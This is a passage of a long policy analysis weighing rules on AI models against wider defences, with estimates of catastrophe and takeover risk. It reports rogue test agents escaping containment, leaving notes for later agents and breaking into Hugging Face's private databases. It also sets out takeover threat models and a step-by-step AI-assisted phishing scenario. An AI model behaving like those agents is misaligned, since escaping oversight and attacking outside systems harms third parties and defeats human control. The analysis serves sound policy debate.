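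Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, estimates how likely these possibilities are in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of all people die on average, and the chance of extinction within 300 years is about 25%. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, 5 from killing people to win or keep power, and only 4 from AI that wants people dead (the figures are rounded). If these estimates are roughly right, RAND's first requirement is wrong for most of the cases in which everyone dies after a takeover. Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative and the notes low-effort, so the breakdown is more useful than the total.

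John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or nearly complete extermination. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all. Defences also tend to fail suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. Levin puts the chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of humanity at 8%, against 29% for extinction or a tiny remnant living under total control. He compares this to plane crashes, which usually kill nobody, though the fatal ones often kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak for a whole planet. The famine that Xia and colleagues describe would kill about 60% of humanity and leave the rest alive, because food stocks and climates differ from place to place. Levin's argument works better for an AI that keeps hunting survivors, but that step again requires robots and secure control.

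### The difference between most people and everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between the first two was greater. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent all future lives.

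Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people. The table shows the share of participants who judged the difference between 80% and 100% dying to be the bigger one, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| What participants read | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
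| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A promise of a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

Most people apparently think first of the victims, and by that measure the death of 80% of people is already close to the worst outcome. The reminder changed many answers, so some participants had probably not considered future generations. But even with the reminder, about half the British sample and most of the American one disagreed with Parfit. An argument that relies on extinction being especially bad therefore needs a moral premise as well as a factual one.

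The public also doesn't automatically put preventing extinction above everything else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American participant put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority.

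### Rules that need only a catastrophe

Many proposed rules don't depend on the risk of extinction. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and RAND's analysis contains no evidence that such incidents are unlikely. The nuclear scenario is the clearest example. RAND concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments bring AI into launch decisions or if AI gains unauthorised access. A rule that kept AI out of those decisions would be worth having to prevent a war that killed 5 million or 5 billion people, even if others would survive it.

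Several people who disagree about extinction agree that the case for reducing AI risk does not depend on extinction being likely. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt doubts that moving the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% should much change what people do. Vermeer rejects a shutdown of AI development but still supports safety research, because the same precautions reduce lesser harms that are more certain.

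Extinction does matter to arguments that count the loss of all future generations, and to measures so drastic that only such a loss could justify them. It also matters to anyone deciding whether to believe the people giving warnings. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant compares the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone to a climate activist's claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill 100% of humanity. Campaigners who make the AI claim rest their case on its least supported step, although most of the rules they want would need only the earlier steps.

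## Restricting models or strengthening defences

Someone who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe might still oppose regulating it. In the worst-case argument, the harm happens partly because AI is "unregulated", which assumes that rules on models would prevent the harm. One alternative is to leave the models mostly alone and strengthen whatever an attack would hit, such as email accounts, hospitals and power grids. Most people in the debate want some of each, but they disagree about which does more good and whether restricting models could backfire.

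### What binds developers in December 2026

Laws now regulate the largest AI developers. The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the stricter rules require developers to evaluate the model, attack it deliberately to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from hackers. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt developers from these duties.

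These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 or later. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models still apply.

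Enforcement of the EU AI Act has barely begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as the 24th, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

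California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. It would also have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

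The Hugging Face break-in tested the weaker law, and California said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Under the statute, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. So hundreds of agents could attack another company without triggering a duty to report it to the state. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law.

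New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In November 2026 California recommended going further, with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). President Trump's administration has tried to override state AI laws by executive order and other means, but none of these attempts is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House of Representatives, is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws.

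At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same day. None of these dates has passed yet, and because the accord is voluntary, a company would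 not break the law by missing one.

### Why supervise the developers?

The best argument for rules on models is that a company doesn't pay the full cost of a disaster it helps cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. On average it saves society $500 million a year, five times its cost. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $100 billion, the safeguard saves its shareholders only about $50 million a year, which is less than it costs, so they are better off without it. The threat of lawsuits doesn't solve this, because a bankrupt company can't pay $1 trillion in damages.

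Companies also have less reason to be careful when nobody can trace the harm to them. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares cars with social media. A carmaker's reputation suffers at once if its cars' brakes fail, whereas researchers still argue about what harm social media has done. The Grok images were as easy to trace as faulty brakes, and some other AI harms will be too. But it could be very hard to establish which model, if any, had helped someone start an epidemic.

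Developers are also much easier to supervise than users. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and thirty-six evaluators can examine those companies' tests fairly closely, but they couldn't watch more than a billion users.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes American legislation that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing, and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

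An outside evaluator working inside the laboratory might have helped in July, when OpenAI restarted its tests too soon after its agents caused an outage. The evaluator could have argued for a longer stop. But OpenAI's own engineers knew about the outage and went ahead, so the evaluator would also have needed the authority to stop the tests.

These laws are so new that there is very little evidence about how well they work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, presents Senate Bill 53 partly as a way to get such evidence. Under the bill, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose what they do, and checks their claims. The lack of evidence is a good reason for transparency rules, but it also means that nobody yet knows which stricter rules would prevent a catastrophe.

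### Defences where the harm occurs

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on how people use AI and where harm would occur. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. A company can release a model to everyone overnight, but organisations take much longer to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs around them. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

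Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, partly because it used data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, as do medical regulators. If all dangerous uses spread this slowly, regulators will have time to deal with each one as it appears.

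Their argument about misuse does not depend on slow adoption. A model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on facts that the model doesn't have. Consider phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal somebody's password. With AI, the attack could go like this:

1. The attacker's program asks a model to summarise what a company's employees have posted about themselves online.
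2. It picks out an accountant who has just written about a conference.
3. It asks for a friendly email that mentions the conference and invites the accountant to open a document.
4. The attacker adds a link to a fake login page, collects the password, and gets into the company's accounts.

A sales team might make the same requests as the attacker in steps 1 to 3, and only the attacker's own program contains the whole plan. A model that refused to write persuasive emails to strangers would be useless for marketing, and one that agreed would sometimes help a thief. Giving the model more information, such as access to users' private files, would help it judge their intentions but also create a new target for hackers.

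Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to stop phishing after the attacker has written the email. Filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block fake pages, and companies can limit what a stolen password opens. These defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual criminals, but they don't think it can be the main protection.

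The example is convincing for phishing, but some requests reveal much more about the user's intent. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a particular virus spread more easily, so a filter can block such questions without inconveniencing many users. A developer can also monitor an account over time. Anthropic caught the attackers of September 2025 that way, although they had misrepresented the purpose of each task to Claude. The argument is therefore strongest against filters that judge one harmless-looking request at a time, and weaker against monitoring.

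Against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend placing defences at the point where people buy materials. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to match a sequence the customer sends. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and why they want the material. This screening doesn't depend on where the customer got the idea, so it works equally well against someone who used a chatbot, a textbook or a downloaded model.

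AI can also weaken this defence. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The experiment shows that screening needs regular updates, but it took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show that the rewritten proteins would have been toxic. Screening also leaves a gap if some suppliers don't do it, so this defence needs its own rule, which would apply to DNA companies rather than AI developers.

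Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a broader policy of resilience. They would fund research on risks, develop early warning systems, help defenders adopt AI, and protect democratic institutions such as a free press. They also support transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which make up most of Senate Bill 53. They disagree mainly with people who want to limit who may have powerful AI, by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies nonproliferation, a term from nuclear weapons control.

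### Replies about speed and scale

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within 2 to 10 years and to become far more capable than people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users set the pace. In one survey, 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software. Doctors could do this without any redesign of their hospitals, because they can consult a chatbot much as they would a colleague. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

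These figures show that people start using AI quickly, but not how much depends on it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. The group's better argument is that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, so slow adoption in hospitals would not protect anyone from what happens inside those companies.

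Criminals are also quick to adopt AI, since they have no safety regulator and don't mind if a tool fails most of the time. They took up the hacking tool ARTEX within months of its release. This counts against relying on slow adoption to limit misuse, because attackers can change their methods within weeks, while a hospital may take years to change its own.

The disagreement about scale is harder to settle. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and ordinary security are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, partly because they give people time to develop something better. It doubts that they would work against a much stronger opponent. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security problems into those where your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and those where it isn't. A good password is enough against an ordinary thief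 but useless against Mossad, so the only good plan is not to have Mossad as an enemy. The group thinks the same would apply to a superintelligent AI, and that developers therefore have to make sure it doesn't want to attack anyone.

If AI systems become that capable, the group is probably right that email filters won't protect us. But nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI has the right aims, and defenders will have AI too. The comparison is therefore a good reason to work on the models' aims alongside defences, not instead of them. It also has little bearing on criminals who use today's models, against whom good passwords still work.

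After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They also rejected the idea that self-improving AI would become superintelligent, arguing that most limits on its power lie outside the software. The guide predates the events of 2026, so it can't show whether those events have changed their minds. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026.

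The guide's claim that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed" now looks doubtful, because the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in harmed another company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running thousands of agents with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. That would make the claim consistent with the break-in, but rules about deployment would then have to cover what companies do with models they haven't released.

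### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit what any national law can do about misuse. The EU can fine a foreign developer that sells in Europe, and Arab 48 reports that the EU also sent requests for information to Chinese companies. But the EU can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a criminal can switch to a model that will help if Claude refuses.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are still some months behind. Leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models trail the most capable systems by more than that. An average can also hide big differences between tasks, because a model may match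 its rivals at programming but be far behind at biology.

Models that lag behind the leading ones can still be good enough to attack neglected computers. The ARTEX attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models, so stricter safeguards on the leading models would have done little to stop them.

A rule on closed models can still give people time to strengthen defences, provided they use it. Suppose a company's new model can find a kind of software flaw that no earlier model could, and open-weight models catch up six months later. If the company restricts this ability to vetted defenders, those defenders have six months to search their own systems first. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, since PHP's developers needed only ten weeks to prepare their fixes, but much too short to replace the old computers in a country's hospitals or build a vaccine factory.

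Governments could try to gain time by banning the release of powerful models' weights. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would work, because many organisations already publish their methods and training keeps getting cheaper. Developers in other countries could still publish, so a ban would need an international agreement that included China. Their objection is weaker for the most powerful models, which still need huge data centres that are hard to hide. A ban that slowed the spread of these models by two years would give defenders four times as long as the six months in the example.

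Downloads matter least for the takeover scenario. National rules could work quite well there, at least while all the companies that can build the most capable systems are in a few countries.

### What rules could cost

Opponents of regulation say it delays useful products. The most specific figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, which estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions.

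The figure is weak evidence about rules on the most powerful models, because it covers state laws in general, and the 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025 dealt with many subjects. A law that makes a few developers publish safety reports would probably slow adoption much less than conflicting rules for every business that uses a chatbot. Still, if a rule delayed a model that helped to find a new antibiotic, some patients who could have lived would die, and no one would be able to identify them.

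Restrictions could also weaken defenders. Finding and repairing a flaw takes much the same skills as finding and attacking it. If developers train models to refuse such work, honest engineers lose the help, while determined attackers can use other models. With the PHP flaws, for example, AI-assisted audits found the danger before any known criminal use. Developers can avoid much of this problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access, but a volunteer who maintains a small free software project may find it harder to get vetted than a bank does.

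Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about concentrated power. If only a few companies may build strong models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a weakness in one model will affect every product built on it. Computer worms spread easily in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A few companies with sole access to the best AI would also be better placed to attempt the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. But making powerful AI widely available could be disastrous if it tends to escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and don't think a compromise would resolve it.

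Amodei's critics say his rules would protect his own company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Large firms can benefit from rules that hurt them if their smaller rivals suffer more. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of that revenue on it, while one with $100 million spends 5%. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group, made a similar point about differing state laws and warned that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

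Lawmakers can largely avoid this by exempting small firms. Senate Bill 53 and the FRONTIER Act do so by covering only models above the same computing threshold, so most start-ups have no obligations under them. But a dangerous smaller model could also fall outside the rules.

A self-interested person can still be right, so it makes more sense to judge the proposal by whom each part would hurt than by Amodei's motives. The wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly hurt whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. The power to block training runs gives more reason for suspicion. If officials relied on advice from the established companies, they might let those companies continue and stop a newcomer that was catching up. Evaluators with no ties to the industry would reduce that danger, but the people who understand these models best often work for the companies or hope to.

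### Is ordinary carelessness the real problem?

Some critics go further and say that AI needs little special attention because the danger comes from people, such as managers who believe exaggerated claims, engineers who forget to test things, officials who look after themselves, and malicious users. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. In their reconstruction, AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, so we can reduce the threat by correcting those failings, which we have good reasons to do anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

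Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view, including the default passwords that ARTEX exploited, xAI's unprotected image editor and OpenAI's hasty restart. Better passwords and more patience would have prevented a lot of harm, and the case for them doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks have this form but reject the conclusion. People can work on ordinary failings and extreme scenarios at once, and may need to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter. July illustrates this. Few security managers would have listed "agents leave notes for later agents" as a danger before the investigators described it.

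They also doubt that every danger involves a human failing. Several careful research groups could each publish harmless results that become dangerous when combined. A defender of the argument can reply that not foreseeing the combination was itself a failing. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing by definition, the advice to correct human failings means only that we should prevent bad outcomes.

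Their most practical objection is that people may not be able to improve enough. Security experts have spent decades asking the public to choose better passwords. Leading AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk that some must be badly wrong. If superintelligence is dangerous, humanity may get only one chance to handle it. This objection supports safeguards that still work when people make mistakes, such as software that refuses default passwords, but it doesn't by itself show that those safeguards should restrict AI models.

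### Which approach fits which scenario

The table shows what each approach could plausibly contribute. Extinction has no row because it would result from one of the other scenarios.

| Scenario | Rules on models | Defences elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Require safeguards on image generators | Make platforms and app stores remove images and "nudify" apps |
| Fewer jobs for young people | Very little, since the AI does what its makers intend | Training, income support and help with finding work |
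| Gradual loss of influence | Little, unless they slow automation | New taxes, stronger institutions, staff who can work without AI |
| Coup | Inspect models for secret loyalties | Shared access to AI, limits on automating armies |
| Pandemic | Keep filters on the leading models | DNA screening, early detection, vaccines |
| Cyberattack | Monitor accounts, give defenders early access | Faster repairs, manual controls, spare equipment |
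| Takeover | Test and supervise models before and during internal use | Secure networks, strict limits on what agents can reach |

Defences against pandemics and cyberattacks work against every attacker, including those without AI. Most would be worth having even if the fears about AI proved wrong. Rules on leading models can delay attackers and perhaps discourage the least determined, but one with a good enough open-weight model can avoid them.

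A government can also target one harm, such as sexual deepfakes, without deciding whether AI in general is dangerous. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudify" apps off their services. The ban covers the tools, and the requests concern how people find them.

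Rules on models matter most for the takeover scenario, because the danger would begin inside a developer's own computers. Outside defences helped in July, when Hugging Face locked the agents out, but only after they had reached private databases. A duty to publish a report before release would not have applied to a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A law to reduce this risk would have to cover models during training and testing, and require companies to report escapes even if nobody was hurt.

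## How much weight an uncertain worst case deserves

A law covering models in training would cost money now and might guard against a disaster that was never going to happen. Judging whether the law is worth having requires some idea of how likely the disaster is, and a way to decide when nobody can measure that likelihood.

### Percentages for something that has never happened

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. Gulf News also quotes Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, who calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific".

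Other researchers give higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates may differ less than they appear to. A constant risk of 10% per decade would reach 50% after about 66 years, so Hubinger and Irving could hold the same view. Williams's figure is conditional, and he might give a much lower one for the future he expects.

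Estimates vary even more because people mean different things by "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known estimates from about 10% to 99.9%. It gives Christiano's as 46%, although he puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The 46% covers every way in which people might irreversibly ruin their future within ten years of building powerful AI.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Only about 10% of those contacted replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

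The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and last asked them about catastrophes in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the panel's surveys with two others, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a poll of the audience at a Harvard debate.

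| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, at any time | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same, if AI advances "unimpeded" | 40–60% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, rapid progress | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion, by 2050 | 62% |
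| 272 experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost by 2030, for each of 18 kinds of risk | Over 10% each |

The Harvard figure mostly reflects who goes to such events. Wording can matter as much as who is asked. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the answer was 2098.

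Abbass is right that these estimates of extinction risk are not measurements. We can check a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain by counting how many of a hundred such days were wet, but nobody can do this for extinction. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues also distrusted such forecasts, which is partly why they studied what an AI would need to kill everyone instead of how likely it was to try.

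But people who decline to give a number are still judging how likely the worst case is. Abbass himself does so when he says that the situation is "still controllable". Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, does the same in his interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He could not rule out extinction by AI but called it a "made-up risk", comparable to aliens landing tomorrow. A number would at least make clear whether a "low" probability means 5% or one in a billion.

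The surveys are better evidence of disagreement than of danger. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the AI Impacts researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, so an outsider can't simply trust the experts. A reader of Hanania's article adds that some low estimates probably assume governments will step in. Some of the institute's forecasters expected a smaller disaster to bring in protective rules before a larger one could happen, so citing their forecasts as a reason not to have rules would be circular.

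### Being right about progress

Most forecasts of AI's abilities over the past two years have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey did worse, giving a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

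Some forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, when the actual score was 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and the best score was 82%.

People who correctly expected rapid AI progress are not necessarily right to expect disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied a closely related question. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events over the next few years and to estimate the risk of human extinction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. The participants underestimated AI progress here too. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad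 in July 2025. But the most accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate, and the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero for every long-term risk.

This result is limited because it rests on only 38 questions, some of them about hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Participants expected too much progress on those, so people don't always underestimate technology. But the result does mean that nobody can yet cite a good short-term record as proof of good judgement about extinction. The individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. That rule works well for test scores, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no trend to extend, and a forecast of "no change" would be right every year until the catastrophe happened.

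Progress in AI is also only one step towards harm. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. AI's abilities far exceeded expectations, but its economic effects did not. Better AI helps attackers, but it also helps people who repair software and design vaccines.

Even so, someone who has been surprised by how fast AI has progressed should probably worry somewhat more. The expert panel's median estimates for 2100 are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepts those estimates and thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance would have an overall estimate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If the events of 2026 raise that 30% to 70%, the overall estimate rises to 7.6%. This substantial increase comes entirely from the forecast of progress, and the 10% is still a guess.

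### Combining risks without counting them twice

A reader who finds each scenario unlikely might still worry that at least one will happen. If four catastrophes each have a 2% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. But if all four would always happen together, the chance is only 2%. A misaligned AI that used a pandemic and a cyberattack to seize power would bring about three of the scenarios at once, so adding up their probabilities would count the same disaster three times.

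In the survey, 272 experts gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 85%. The institute's expert panel gave only a 62% chance, by 2050, of an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower death threshold. The surveys differ partly because gradual losses from inequality or environmental damage could count in one and not in the other. But the 18 risks must also overlap a great deal, since weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities are partly different names for the same events. With enough overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be not much more than 10%.

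Steps within one scenario can also depend on each other. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks down the idea that a new superintelligence could cause a catastrophe within days or weeks. In simplified form, there are six conditions:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe.
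3. If it does not, it quickly learns what it needs.
4. It quickly turns this knowledge into control over weapons, networks or other powerful systems.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly does so.

Luuk gives no probabilities for the six conditions. The second and third are alternatives, so at even odds the agent gets the knowledge it needs in 75% of cases. The fifth more or less follows from the earlier ones, so it barely lowers the probability. With even odds for the other three, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 9.4%. A sceptic might treat the conditions as six coin tosses and get 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of six.

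Some of the steps also share a cause. An agent that could do everything with software might both learn and gain control quickly. One that needed laboratory experiments would have to wait for the results however clever it was, which is Luuk's main reason for doubting the fast version of the scenario. Carlsmith's takeover estimates already allow for such links.

### What a $100 billion measure has to achieve

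The usual way to compare a certain cost with an uncertain loss is to multiply the loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss. If a measure costs $100 billion and is meant to prevent a loss of $10 trillion, its cost is 1% of the loss, so it pays for itself only if it cuts the probability of the loss by at least one percentage point.

| Risk without the measure | Share of the risk it removes | Cut in percentage points | Average saving |
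|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | 0.5 | $50 billion |
| 5% | Half | 2.5 | $250 billion |
| 1% | All | 1 | $100 billion |
| 50% | A hundredth | 0.5 | $50 billion |

A measure that removes a tenth of a 5% risk of losing $10 trillion fails the test, and so does one that removes a hundredth of a 50% risk. Each lowers the probability of the loss by half a percentage point, and the test depends on that reduction rather than on the size of the original risk. People who cite a high probability of doom to support a rule, or a low one to oppose it, leave out how much the rule would reduce that probability.

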